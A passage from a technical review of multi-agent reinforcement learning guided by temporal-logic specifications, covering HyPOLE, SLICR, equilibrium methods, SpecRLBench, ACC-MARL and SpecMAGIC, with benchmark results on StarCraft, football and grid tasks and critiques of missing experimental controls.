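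| bane_vs_bane: 24 on each side | Focus fire | QMIX ahead by up to about 90 points; VDN also far ahead |
| 5m_vs_6m: five marines against six | Kiting | No clear difference |
| MMM: ten on each side, with a Medivac | Healing | Ahead with all four, by up to about 50 points for QTRAN |
| MMM2: as MMM, but outnumbered | Healing | QMIX clearly ahead; IQL about 5% against 0%; QTRAN 0% with either reward |
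| corridor: six zealots against 24 zerglings | Choke point | QMIX up to about 60%, against under 5% |

The most striking result is on the corridor map, which researchers consider one of the hardest. Zealots are stronger than zerglings, but they lose if the zerglings surround them. After five million training steps, the agents with the choke-point formula formed a line across the passage. The plain QMIX agents split into three groups, one of them a single zealot surrounded by more than ten zerglings.

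The large gain on bane_vs_bane is harder to interpret. Samvelyan and colleagues found that IQL easily learned to win this map with the standard reward, while the other algorithms struggled. The standard reward is therefore enough for learning to win there, and the formula seems to have helped QMIX and VDN with a difficulty that comes from the algorithms themselves.

On 5m_vs_6m, the kiting formula did no better than the standard reward. Rafieioskouei and colleagues also tried focus fire on this map. It won fewer battles than kiting with every algorithm, so it probably did worse than the standard reward. A designer therefore has to choose a tactic that suits the map, and here the evidence for that choice came from the same battles used to measure success.

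### Noisy observations and wildfires

MessySMAC makes these battles less predictable by adding random errors to the agents' observations and starting each battle with 10 or 12 random steps. With the focus-fire formula, QMIX and QTRAN won up to 25% of battles on the noisy version of 8m, but IQL still won none. No algorithm won any there with the standard reward. On the noisy MMM map, the healing formula raised VDN's win rate from under 10% to about 35%, but QTRAN did worse with it than without it. IQL had the largest gain, up to about 80 points on 3m. Each result comes from five training runs. The noise affects only the agents' observations, and the program still computes the reward from the true state.

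In the wildfire tests, a firefighter and a medic see only what is within a fixed distance. The grids range from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 cells, with up to three fires and two victims. Rafieioskouei and colleagues compared the formula with three hand-written rewards. These gave 20 for each fire or victim and subtracted 10 when the agents lost contact or the medic entered a fire. Some versions also added 100 for finishing the mission. HyPOLE's agents nearly always needed fewer steps. The exception was on the 5-by-5 grid with three fires, where QTRAN did better with two of the hand-written rewards.

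As in HypRL's grid experiments, though, the formula contained information that the hand-written rewards lacked. It requires agents to get closer to a fire or victim at each step until they put out the fire or save the victim. It would have been fairer to compare the formula with a hand-written reward that included a bonus for each step toward a fire or victim.

### Changing "for all" to "there exists"

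As a test, Rafieioskouei and colleagues changed the Medivac's quantifier from "for all" to "there exists". This raised the win rates of QMIX and VDN on MMM and slightly improved QMIX on MMM2. On the noisy MMM map, it helped QMIX and QTRAN, though the "for all" version had hindered QTRAN. In the 8-by-8 wildfire, VDN converged after 500,000 steps instead of 800,000.

The HyPOLE paper attributes the improvement to a larger space of policies. But the encoder-decoder's prediction depends only on the agent's observation, so the agent's recurrent network could in principle have computed the same prediction. As in HypRL, the quantifier doesn't affect the reward for a given set of runs. The change in the experiment was that one agent gained a second network, trained to predict the state of the whole battle, including the enemy. Such a network can make learning easier by helping the agent pick out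 useful patterns in its observations. Giving the same predictor to the Medivac in plain QMIX, with the standard reward, would test whether the gain has anything to do with HyperLTL.

The predictor is also expensive. Over a million steps on MMM, computing rewards from a "for all" formula added about 7% to the running time, while the "there exists" version added 62%. (The second figure may be slightly too high, because its average leaves out IQL.)

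### Formulas that failed to guide the agents

In HyPOLE's clearest failure, Rafieioskouei and colleagues deliberately removed the requirement to damage enemies from the focus-fire formula, then trained agents on 3m, an easy map, with the rest of the formula. The agents won almost no battles.

Shortening the formula removed the part of the reward that encouraged the agents to shoot, which they had to do deliberately because SMAC turns off StarCraft's automatic return fire. The agents weren't exploiting a badly stated goal, since the shortened formula still ended in "until win" and any team that satisfied it would have won. The wording of the formula mattered similarly in ElSayed-Aly and Feng's button task.

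The failure also makes it unclear how HyPOLE computes its reward. Under the published rules, "φ until win" can never score higher than the highest score "win" has reached so far. If "win" is a plain yes-or-no fact, the score can't rise above its value for "not won yet" until the battle is over, however well the agents fight. The damage requirement could hardly have made such a difference under that reward, so the implementation probably scores "win" by degrees or treats the parts of the formula separately. The paper lets designers set different thresholds for different parts according to their priority, which brings back some of the hand-picked numbers that formulas were supposed to replace.

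On 3m, agents trained with the defence formula retreated and suffered no casualties, as the formula specified. But a team that only retreats runs out of time, which SMAC counts as a defeat.

### Separating the formula from the advice

Samvelyan and colleagues describe the winning tactic on the corridor map, which is to wall off the narrow passage so that the zerglings can't attack from several directions. *SMACv2* (2022) gives the same description. HyPOLE's choke-point formula rewards agents for this tactic, while agents with the standard reward have to discover it. The experiment therefore changed both how the reward was specified and whether it included the winning tactic.

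| QMIX on corridor | Without the choke-point advice | With the choke-point advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Under 5% | Not tested |
| HyperLTL formula | Not tested | Up to about 60% |

The most useful control would be an ordinary reward that encodes the same tactical advice. For example, a programmer could add a bonus to the standard reward for each living zealot in the passage and for damage dealt from there, and tune it as carefully as the formula. If QMIX then also won about 60% of battles, the advice would explain the improvement. If it won far fewer, some of the improvement would come from how the formula combines the requirements. The other missing test, a formula that mentions only damage, kills and victory, would show whether robustness scores help without new tactical knowledge.

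Rafieioskouei and colleagues could reply that the method is meant to pass on tactics, which they list among the advantages of formal specifications. The corridor experiment is good evidence that a formula can do this, although a few lines of ordinary reward code can also describe where to stand. The agents also had to learn much that the formulas leave out. When Samvelyan and colleagues scripted a team to attack the nearest enemy together until it died, the team did relatively poorly across the benchmark, so focus fire alone doesn't win most battles.

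HyPOLE replaces the standard reward, so a bad tactic changes what the agents are trying to achieve, as the defence formula did. Adding a potential-based bonus to the standard reward would give the same hint without changing the Nash equilibria. The potential would be the number of living zealots in the passage, set to zero at the end of the battle. A wrong hint could still steer the team to a worse equilibrium.

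Plain QMIX may also have explored too little to find the tactic by itself. In HyPOLE's experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, which is 1% of the five million steps on corridor. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that insufficient exploration limited agents' performance on many of the hardest maps. Running plain QMIX with a slower decline in random actions would show how much of the gap on corridor comes from the exploration schedule.

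## SLICR and equilibrium methods: specifications against opponents

HyPOLE's agents fought StarCraft's scripted AI, so they could treat the enemy as a fixed part of the environment. When opponents vary or have their own goals, the designer has to decide what to assume about them, because the team's specification doesn't cover this. For example, training both a ship and a pirate on the requirement "the ship reaches port and the pirate never catches it" would teach the pirate to keep out of the way. SLICR, by the same researchers as HyPOLE, trains agents to respond to a varied set of opponents. Equilibrium methods instead give each side its own specification and look for behaviour that no side would benefit from abandoning.

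### A reply to every pirate

Rafieioskouei and colleagues write SLICR's specifications in Strategy Logic. Unlike HyperLTL, which quantifies over runs, Strategy Logic quantifies over strategies. A strategy is a rule for how an agent acts after every history it might observe. The formula assigns each strategy to an agent and uses ordinary LTL to describe the run that the strategies produce together.

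In their example, a ship starts in cell b of a 3-by-3 grid and a pirate starts in e, the centre. The cells have the same letters as in the wildfire example, with a, b and c in the bottom row. The ship has to reach h, at the top, without ever being in the pirate's cell. Neither can move directly between e and b or between e and h, so the ship has to pass through d on the left or f on the right. If ψ stands for the ship's task, there are two ways to specify it:

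- ∃y ∀x (ship, y)(pirate, x). ψ means that one ship strategy works against every pirate strategy.
- ∀x ∃y (pirate, x)(ship, y). ψ means that every pirate strategy has some ship strategy that works against it.

The first formula is false because a pirate can wait on whichever side the ship's route uses. The second is easier to satisfy because the ship's strategy may depend on the pirate's, but it is also false if the pirate can use any strategy. A pirate that heads straight for h gets there in three moves, one fewer than the ship needs, and can stay there forever.

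Rafieioskouei and colleagues therefore work through the example with only four pirate strategies, two of which have the same effect. A response function assigns the ship a route against each of the four.

| Pirate's strategy | First response | Result | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right to f, then down and round to a | Left | Arrives | Left |
| Go left to d and wait | Left | Caught at d | Right |
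| Stay at e | Right | Arrives | Right |
| Stay at e (second version) | Left | Arrives | Left |

The first response function succeeds against three of the four strategies and scores 0.75. Changing the reply to the waiting pirate raises the score to 1.

However, the ship doesn't need different replies in this example, because always going right also beats all four pirates. Against the first pirate, the ship and the pirate swap cells c and f on the second move, but the formula only forbids them from being in the same cell at the same step. If swapping cells counted as being caught, the ship would need to vary its route.

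Even then, the ship couldn't tell which reply to use until it was too late, because each side sees only its own position and the ship's observations are the same whichever pirate it faces. As with HypRL's Skolem functions, a suitable reply can exist without any agent being able to carry it out.

### Training against a set of opponents

SLICR starts from a prepared set of opponents, mostly teams trained with standard algorithms, and aims to maximize the average probability of satisfying the formula against strategies drawn from this set. This average replaces the requirement that the formula hold "for all" opponent strategies. An agent that always beats nine opponents and always loses to a tenth therefore scores 0.9, although the formula with "for all" would be false.

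The reward is the robustness of the run so far, recalculated after every step as in HypRL. Rafieioskouei and colleagues make two assumptions to connect this reward to the probability of satisfaction. The first is that a response function that is more likely to reach the maximum robustness is never less likely to satisfy the formula. The second is that the discounted sum of rewards ranks response functions in the same order as their chances of reaching that maximum. HypRL's proofs rely on similar assumptions without stating them. The assumptions are not guaranteed to hold, and the agent that waited at the wall in the HypRL section shows how the second can fail.

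Some opponents in the set may act at random, and learning from them can mislead the agent. Rafieioskouei and colleagues train a classifier to recognize such opponents from the agent's observations, then drop the experience against them from the main training. They call this filter a shield, though it never blocks an action. In their predator-prey test, they chose the opponents and labelled the random ones to train the classifier, so they could have left those out. The filter would be more useful for opponents of unknown origin. It also weakens "for all" further, because agents do not train against erratic opponents.

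The agent still has to work out which opponent it is facing. Predicting or representing other agents' behaviour for this purpose is known as opponent modelling. SLICR's encoder, a recurrent neural network, compresses the agent's own observations and actions into 32 numbers, called an embedding. During training, other networks use the embedding to reconstruct the opponents' current observations and actions and to predict their next five actions. The encoder learns from the errors:

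loss = observation error + action error + 0.1 × future-action error.

After training, the agent needs only the encoder and its own policy, which takes the embedding as an extra input. SLICR's main theorem assumes that the embedding identifies the opponent's strategy exactly. In the ship example, the embedding would contain nothing about the pirate. Rafieioskouei and colleagues acknowledge that local observations may not be enough to distinguish some strategies.

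### Football, predators and StarCraft

The main baseline is LIAM, a 2021 opponent-modelling method by Georgios Papoudakis and colleagues. It also reconstructs opponents' observations and actions, but learned from each benchmark's usual reward instead of a formula. All results come from ten training runs. "Seen" opponents are those used in training, and "unseen" ones are new.

In the predator-prey test, the prey must be touched by exactly one of three predators, avoid touching two or more at once, and stay inside the arena. SLICR's prey achieved up to 400 more such touches than LIAM's over 100 episodes with seen predators, and up to 200 more with unseen ones. In football, one attacker starting near midfield tries to score against five defenders and a goalkeeper. With all the defenders chasing from behind, SLICR scored about 30 more goals per 100 episodes against seen teams and 20 more against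 unseen ones. With four defenders in front of the attacker, the advantage fell to at most 10 goals.

The largest difference was on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_3z, where three Stalkers fight three Zealots. SLICR won every battle against seen opponents after about 700,000 steps, while LIAM won about 40% of them within a million steps. Against unseen opponents, SLICR's win rate reached about 90%, and LIAM rarely won.

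Rafieioskouei and colleagues also compared SLICR's two quantifier orders. Under "for all, there exists", the agent has the embedding and can respond to each opponent. Under "there exists, for all", it learns one strategy for all opponents from its own observations. The table gives medians for seen and unseen opponents, with touches and goals counted over 100 episodes.

| Test | Reply to each opponent | One strategy for all | Network parameters |
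|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, touches | 2,765 / 2,749 | 2,239 / 2,369 | 250,000 vs 111,000 |
| Football, defenders behind, goals | 47 / 37 | 12 / 14 | 630,000 vs 334,000 |
| Football, two defenders in front, goals | 40 / 44 | 24 / 12 | 630,000 vs 334,000 |
| StarCraft 3m, wins | 99% / 89% | 96% / 87% | 636,000 vs 445,000 |
| StarCraft 2s3z, wins | 98% / 98% | 98% / 92% | 748,000 vs 496,000 |
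| StarCraft 3s_vs_3z, wins | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 645,000 vs 451,000 |

Agents that responded to each opponent did much better in football, but their networks were also nearly twice as large and had the extra task of predicting opponents. As with HyPOLE's predictor, these additions alone could have improved the results, even if the agent played the same way against every opponent.

In StarCraft the two versions were close, and on 3s_vs_3z the single strategy did as well against unseen opponents, so adapting to opponents can't explain why SLICR beat LIAM by so much there. The formula explains part of the gap, since SLICR's win rate against unseen opponents on this map was up to 35 points lower when Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained it with the usual reward instead. The remaining gap to LIAM is large and may come from predicting future actions or from other differences between the networks.

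The formula's benefit also varied by task. On the two easier StarCraft maps, it sped up early learning, but training with and without it led to similar final win rates. In the football scenario with all the defenders behind, the usual reward did better than the formula against unseen teams for most of training.

The unseen opponents covered a fairly narrow range. On 3s_vs_3z, the agents trained against five teams that had learned with VDN or QMIX, then faced five that had learned with QTRAN in the test. The football test was broader and included a zonal defence that no training team used. None of these opponents could change its strategy after losing, so the results don't show how SLICR would fare against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

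### A football formula that doesn't require a goal

SLICR's football formula lists ten checkpoints on the way to the goal, followed by a shot on target and then a goal. It connects these stages with an operator called "weak then". The paper defines "A weak then B" as "A and later B, or eventually A". Any run with A and later B also has A at some point, so this is equivalent to "eventually A".

The entire chain therefore reduces to "eventually reach the first checkpoint". In the version with defenders in front, an attacker that passes the first checkpoint and then keeps the ball away from the defenders satisfies the formula without ever shooting. Progress after the first checkpoint couldn't raise the reward either, because the robustness score is the higher of the scores for "A and later B" and "eventually A", and the score for "eventually A" is never lower.

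The trained attackers did score goals, so the program probably rewards the later stages separately. If so, the experiments are evidence for a checkpoint-based reward but don't test the published formula. The StarCraft formula has a similar gap because it uses "weak until", which doesn't require the second condition ever to happen. A team that came out ahead in every exchange of damage would satisfy the formula even if it never won the battle.

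### What an equilibrium promises

Suppose the pirate can only wait at d or at f. If it has always waited at d, the ship's best reply is to go right, which works until the pirate notices and switches to f. A ship that chooses its side at random gets through half the time, whatever the pirate does. If the pirate also chooses at random, neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Against a familiar opponent, the best reply wins more often than the equilibrium strategy, but it is easier to exploit.

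The ship's guarantee of one half depends on the two sides having exactly opposite goals. When goals partly overlap, or there are more than two parties, an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the others don't follow theirs. Equilibrium methods are therefore most useful when a designer can assign every agent's policy and wants no agent to have a reason to deviate.

### Four cars at an intersection

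Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, give each agent its own specification. An agent's score is its probability of satisfying that specification, and social welfare is the average score. They look for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε in score by changing only its own policy, and prefer equilibria with high welfare.

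In their example, a blue, a green and an orange car travel along one road, and a black car crosses it. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars. The other three must cross before the black car, and the blue car must also stay a car length ahead of the green and orange ones. At most three cars can achieve their goals, and only if the black car stands still. But the blue car always has a gap behind it, and the black car can reach its goal by driving into that gap. The algorithm therefore rejects this plan and settles on one where the blue and black cars succeed.

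The algorithm works in two phases. It first breaks each specification into subgoals and learns joint policies for reaching them, treating the agents as one team. It does this for every subset of agents, since some agents may have to fail their specifications, and ranks the resulting plans by welfare. It then checks each plan in turn by working out how well an agent could do if it broke the plan and all the others tried to stop it. If no agent could gain more than ε by deviating, the algorithm adds the others' punishing responses to the plan and returns it.

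Any plan the algorithm returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium with a probability that the designer chooses. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and one it finds may not have the highest possible welfare. In a variant where the blue car doesn't have to keep its distance, three cars could succeed if the blue one waited in the intersection until the others caught up. The algorithm's search doesn't include this plan, so only two succeed.

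Jothimurugan and colleagues compared their search with two other methods. One estimates a model of the environment and computes an equilibrium backwards from the end. The other gives each agent a reward machine and trains the agents in parallel, adapting the method of Neary and colleagues. In the table, the first number is the welfare and the second is the largest gain any agent could make by deviating.

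| Task | Search | Model-based equilibrium | Separate reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.51 |
| Four cars, as above | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.22 |
| Four cars, blue need not keep its distance | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.20 |
| Five cars | 0.58 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.01 | No result within 24 hours |

On another task with three cars, the model-based method had higher welfare (0.98 against 0.90), but only four of its ten runs finished in time. The separate learners did badly throughout, which suggests that a reward machine for each agent isn't enough when the agents' goals conflict.

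The search takes a lot of computation because the number of joint policies it learns grows roughly as (k² + 1)ⁿ for n agents with specifications of size k. With k = 3, this is about 100 for two agents and 10,000 for four. The five-car task took 62 million steps. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has seen before, and agents that can see one another's actions. In the experiments, a car that tries to move stays put 5% of the time, so other drivers who saw only its position couldn't tell a deliberate deviation from a chance failure to move. The method suits small systems with a central planner, such as a few vehicles following an agreed protocol.

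### Adding the specifications together

Combining several specifications into one objective takes less computation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) maximizes a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying each one. Its algorithm, ALMANAC, handles any LTL formula, including those about runs that never end.

ALMANAC gives a reward of 1 in each accepting state of a formula's automaton and discounts only at those states. A patrol that reaches an accepting state every ten steps therefore earns as much as one that stays in accepting states, which wasn't true of ElSayed-Aly and Feng's reward. But without a discount between rewards, wrong value estimates can persist. If two states lead only to each other and give no reward, and the agent has estimated both at 5, updating each estimate from the other leaves both at 5.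 ALMANAC avoids this by waiting for a reward, or for a state with an estimated value of zero, before it updates the estimates. It also learns a second, ordinary value function and uses it to choose the faster of two policies that are equally likely to satisfy the specifications.

Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable discount exists, but how close it must be to 1 depends on the environment, as with the earlier reward. With a discount of 0.99, a run that visits accepting states 100 times and then fails forever earns 63% as much reward as one that never fails.

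They also prove that ALMANAC converges to the best joint policy if agents use what the paper calls global policies, and otherwise to one that no single agent can improve. The proof assumes, among other things, that under any policy the agents can eventually get from every state of the environment and automata to every other. Taken literally, this excludes specifications that agents can violate permanently, unless restarting an episode counts as a transition between states.

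These guarantees cover the weighted sum, which all the agents share. At the intersection, equal weights would favour the plan in which three cars succeed and the black one stands still. If the black car's owner could reprogram it, that plan would fail. The method therefore suits a single operator who controls all the agents and has to balance several requirements, and it doesn't address opponents.

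### Probability thresholds and rational opponents

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, return to agents with separate goals and add a probability threshold to each goal, such as "collect a coin of my own colour before any other, with probability at least 0.4". They look for an equilibrium in which a chosen agent meets its threshold. The other agents also try to raise their own chances of success, but may not meet their thresholds.

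The reward is the sparse pass-or-fail one, paid at the end of an episode. Without discounting, its average is exactly the probability of satisfaction, so the order-preservation problem in SLICR doesn't arise. Discounting brings back the preference for quick success if episodes can end early. To keep the error below ξ in episodes of at most H steps, it is enough to choose

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

For an error of at most 0.05 over 256 steps, this gives about 0.9998.

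To compensate for the sparse reward, Adalat and colleagues reuse each recorded run for other stages of the task, much as Q-learning with reward machines does. They could also have added a potential-based bonus for progress without changing the equilibria.

Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q, an algorithm that computes an equilibrium at every state, converges under conditions that include the agents trying every reachable combination of state and joint action infinitely often. But it finished on only one of the eight test games, a repeated Stag Hunt, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the other seven. For those seven, they used faster algorithms with no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

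They then tested the trained policies in two ways. To check the thresholds, they ran 1,000 new episodes for each training run, enough to estimate a success rate to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the coin game, one agent succeeded in about 50% of episodes, so its true rate was very likely above the required 40%. This result holds only while the other agents keep to their trained policies.

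To check stability, all agents but one were frozen, and that agent was trained further to see if it could improve. The gains, summed over the agents, were below 0.05 in seven games and 0.206 in a game about harvesting apples from a shared orchard. Small gains are encouraging, but a search with a limited budget can miss a better reply. Training opponents against SLICR's finished agents in the same way would be a useful test of SLICR.

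The reported success rates were above 90% in six of the eight games, but each rate is for the most successful agent in that game. In one game, a guard kept an intruder from its goal in 97.9% of episodes, so the intruder succeeded in at most 2.1%.

In another game, the specification required a guard to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but an intruder playing its best could hold that probability to about 0.13. Even if each player may fall 0.05 short of its best reply, the probability at equilibrium can't exceed about 0.18. More training couldn't fix this, so the designer would have to lower the threshold or change the game. A threshold that looks modest when the designer considers only the guard may be unreachable once the intruder has a goal too.

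*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) combines the two approaches by giving each agent a reward machine and a model of the other agents. Its algorithms, CROM and QROM, reuse experience across the machine's states and predict the other agents' actions. Each agent knows only its own reward machine, so the methods suit agents whose owners won't disclose their goals. Subramanian and colleagues prove convergence when agents store their estimates in tables, which limits the guarantee to fairly small environments. In cooperative, competitive and mixed tasks, CROM and QROM needed less experience than existing methods to learn effective policies. Like most reward-machine methods, they maximize discounted reward, so a designer who needs a particular probability of success would have to check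 it separately.

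## SpecRLBench and SpecMAGIC: specifications not seen in training

A team trained to satisfy one formula may fail on another. If a warehouse manager changes the order of deliveries, the automaton and the reward based on it also change, and the robots may have to train again from the start. Even small environments have too many possible tasks to retrain for each one. Suppose each of three robots must visit three regions in order, choosing from four colours and never visiting the same colour twice in a row. Each robot has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible tasks, so the team has 36³ = 46,656. Some researchers therefore train a single policy that takes the specification as an input, then test it on formulas not seen in training.

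### Turning a formula into an input

Such a policy chooses an action from the state s and a formula φ. In each training episode, the program draws new tasks and computes the reward from them. The aim is to maximize the average probability of satisfaction over all the formulas the program might draw.

A neural network needs the formula as numbers, so one approach encodes the whole remaining task as a vector. LTL2Action, a method for single agents, shortens the formula by progression as the agent completes parts of it, then encodes the formula's structure. RAD-Embeddings instead encodes an automaton, using an encoder trained in advance.

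The other approach breaks the formula into successive goals. For example, in the automaton for ¬yellow U (blue ∧ ◇green), blue leads from the start to the next stage, and yellow leads to a dead end. The first goal is therefore "reach blue and avoid yellow", and the second is "reach green". *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives the policy the whole sequence of goals, while GenZ-LTL, the method introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), gives it only the current goal.

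Knowing the whole sequence lets an agent plan ahead. Suppose an agent must reach blue and then green. One blue region is 2 steps away but 10 steps from green, while another is 4 steps away and 3 steps from green. An agent that sees only "reach blue" will choose the nearer region and need 12 steps instead of 7. But a policy trained on short sequences may handle longer ones badly. In tests with moderately long formulas, Guo and colleagues found that DeepLTL's successful runs were shorter than GenZ-LTL's (220 steps against 255), but it succeeded less often (91% against 99%). With longer formulas, DeepLTL was worse on both measures (505 steps against 409, and 87% success against 98%).

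GenZ-LTL's program also relabels the sensor readings so that the policy receives only the distances to the target and to the regions it must avoid, whatever their colours. An agent that has learned to reach a blue target can then use the same skill to reach a green one.

### Agents trained alone and tested together

In April 2026, the same group published a benchmark for comparing such methods. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, include a multi-agent test in which two agents move among coloured regions, using distance sensors to detect the regions and each other. A single formula covers both agents. The test has three types of specification:

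- **Independent:** each agent has its own task. For example, agent 1 must reach blue and then green, avoiding magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, while agent 2 has a similar task with other colours.
- **Cooperative:** the agents must be in the right places at the same time. For example, both must be in blue, later both in yellow, and finally both in green.
- **Mixed:** the agents have separate tasks but must also coordinate at some stages, for instance by being in blue and green at the same time.

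For each method, Guo and colleagues took a policy trained on a single agent and gave a copy to every agent in the team. A central program turned the team's formula into an automaton, picked the shortest path to acceptance, and gave each agent its part of the current goal. The evaluation did not count collisions.

The table shows success rates in the region environment. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method, searches the automaton for a sequence of goals and has a policy carry them out. The "new" formulas are longer than those in training.

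| Method | One agent, familiar formulas | One agent, new formulas | Two agents, independent | Two agents, cooperative | Two agents, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 60% | 44% | 63% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| RAD-Embeddings | 92% | 69% | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | Not run | Not run | Not run |

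All five methods were trained with the same reward, +1 for reaching the current goal and −1 for entering a region to avoid, so the differences between them come from how they represent the task and handle safety. RAD-Embeddings and LTL2Action could not be used in the team test without major changes because they encode the whole formula at once. For a team, that encoding would mix both agents' tasks in one vector, and it is unclear how to extract one agent's task from it.

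Cooperative formulas were the hardest for every method, but the agents rarely broke a safety requirement on them. Pairs of agents using GenZ-LTL broke one in 1% of runs and ran out of time in 30%. Each stage of these tasks ends only when both agents are in place at the same time, so the faster agent has to wait for the slower one.

The independent results are more surprising. If two agents each succeed 98% of the time and neither affects the other, both should succeed about 96% of the time. GenZ-LTL's pairs succeeded only 80% of the time on formulas of similar difficulty. The central program's choice of path may be partly responsible. For ◇blue₁ ∧ ◇green₂, the shortest path is a single transition on which both facts are true, so the program can require two independent agents to arrive at the same time even though the formula doesn't.

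Guo and colleagues conclude that some specifications need communication or policies designed for coordination. For instance, an agent that must wait for a teammate to finish part of its task needs to know how far the teammate has progressed. They acknowledge that the shortest path may not be the best way to divide the work.

### Agents that know one another's tasks

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2025) introduces ACC-MARL, a method for training agents together on changing tasks. Each agent is given an automaton for a task such as "reach token 6, then token 8". The tokens lie in rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on the matching button, so the agents often have to help each other.

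After every step, the program updates each automaton to cover only the remaining task and encodes it as a vector with the RAD-Embeddings encoder. Each agent receives the vectors for all the agents' tasks and the full state of the grid. The agents learned to hold doors open for each other. In one run, an agent with no task pressed a button so that its partner could take a shortcut.

The team's reward is 1 when all tasks are complete and 0 otherwise. Yalcinkaya and colleagues add potential-based shaping in which agent i's potential is 1 once its own task is complete. They say this preserves the optimum. But they don't set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so an agent that has finished its own task keeps a bonus even if the team fails.

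This bonus can favour selfish behaviour. For example, an agent might always reach its own token by going straight for it, but leave the team with a 50% chance of success. Without discounting, its average reward is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it helps its partner first, both tasks succeed 70% of the time and neither succeeds otherwise, so its average reward is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues found that every version of the method got stuck on poor policies without the shaping. With it, agents trained on random automata of up to five states completed 74% to 87% of tasks like those in training, depending on the map. On automata of up to ten states, success fell to between 36% and 56%. Pretraining the encoder made little difference with two agents but helped with four, raising success on tasks like those in training from 57% to 74% on one map and from 60% to 80% on the other.

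The trained agents can also divide tasks among themselves. Before an episode, they add up their estimated returns for every possible assignment and pick the one with the highest total. This raised success on some maps, but the number of assignments grows from 24 for four agents to over 3.6 million for ten.

### SpecMAGIC's planner

*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), presented in October 2026 and from the same group as SpecRLBench, adds a planner to GenZ-LTL. The designer writes an LTL formula for each agent, then adds requirements that connect the agents. "α Req β" means that β must happen before α first does, which is ¬α U β in LTL. "Sync" requires at least m agents to satisfy a condition at the same step, and "Async" lets them do so at different times. These operators are shorthand for longer LTL formulas. Without them, "at least seven of ten agents visit magenta" would need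 a separate clause for each of the 120 possible groups of seven.

An automaton for all these requirements together quickly becomes too large. With three agents it had about 99 states on average and with five about 1,800. With ten, the researchers couldn't finish building it within an hour. The planner avoids it by breaking each requirement into its own sequences of goals and searching for a compatible way to combine them:

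1. It picks a partial plan at random and chooses some requirements to advance.
2. It collects their next goals, together with everything that any requirement currently says to avoid.
3. If reaching the goals would violate one of the conditions to avoid, it discards the combination. Otherwise it saves the longer plan.
4. It repeats this until every sequence is complete.

In one of the paper's runs, agent 0 reached yellow at step 102, and its own formula then allowed it to go to green. But agent 1 had to visit magenta first, so the planner had agent 0 avoid green until agent 1 reached magenta at step 289. The planner then sent agent 0 to green, where it arrived at step 358. Because the designer assigns each agent its own task, the planner mainly determines the order of events and which agents will meet the count requirements.

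Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns satisfies the specification, and that it will almost certainly find a plan eventually if one exists. This doesn't guarantee that the agents can carry out the plan. Planning took 0.02 seconds for three agents and 8.6 seconds for ten. The planner runs again whenever a requirement's automaton changes state, so delays this long could be a problem for moving robots. All the agents must also keep reporting to the planner after training.

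### A reward for one goal at a time

SpecMAGIC trains each agent on random goals, such as "reach blue and avoid yellow", without using the planner or complete formulas. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its target and then gets a new goal. If it enters a region it should avoid or hits another agent, it incurs a cost of 1 and the episode ends. The learning algorithm treats these costs as a constraint instead of subtracting them from the reward.

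There is no team reward. Guo and colleagues argue that an agent couldn't learn coordination from one, because its current goal doesn't show whether it must arrive with a teammate or can go alone. The planner handles coordination instead.

The only baseline is ACC-MARL, because the researchers knew of no other multi-agent method designed for unseen temporal-logic specifications. The table shows success rates for three agents in the region environment. "Familiar" formulas resemble those ACC-MARL was trained on, and "new" ones require longer sequences of goals. ACC-MARL can handle only individual tasks.

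| Requirements | SpecMAGIC, familiar | ACC-MARL, familiar | SpecMAGIC, new | ACC-MARL, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 95% | 21% | 96% | 4% |
| With ordering between agents | 94% | – | 84% | – |
| With counts | 95% | – | 94% | – |
| With both | 91% | – | 83% | – |

The comparison puts ACC-MARL at a disadvantage because it was designed for agents that see the full state of a grid, while the agents here steer continuously and rely on distance sensors. Even on simple tasks with nothing to avoid, ACC-MARL's agents committed violations, presumably collisions, in 19% of runs. Part of the gap therefore comes from steering and safety.

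A second test, on ACC-MARL's own maps, is fairer. There, SpecMAGIC's agents also received the full state and all the agents' current goals. On one two-agent map, they completed 85% of familiar tasks, compared with 82% for ACC-MARL, and 60% of the larger tasks, compared with 52%. On the four-agent map with separate rooms, they completed 95% of familiar tasks, compared with 80% for ACC-MARL, and 84% of the larger tasks, compared with 39%. SpecMAGIC thus keeps its advantage on new tasks, but its advantage on familiar ones is much smaller than in the region environment.

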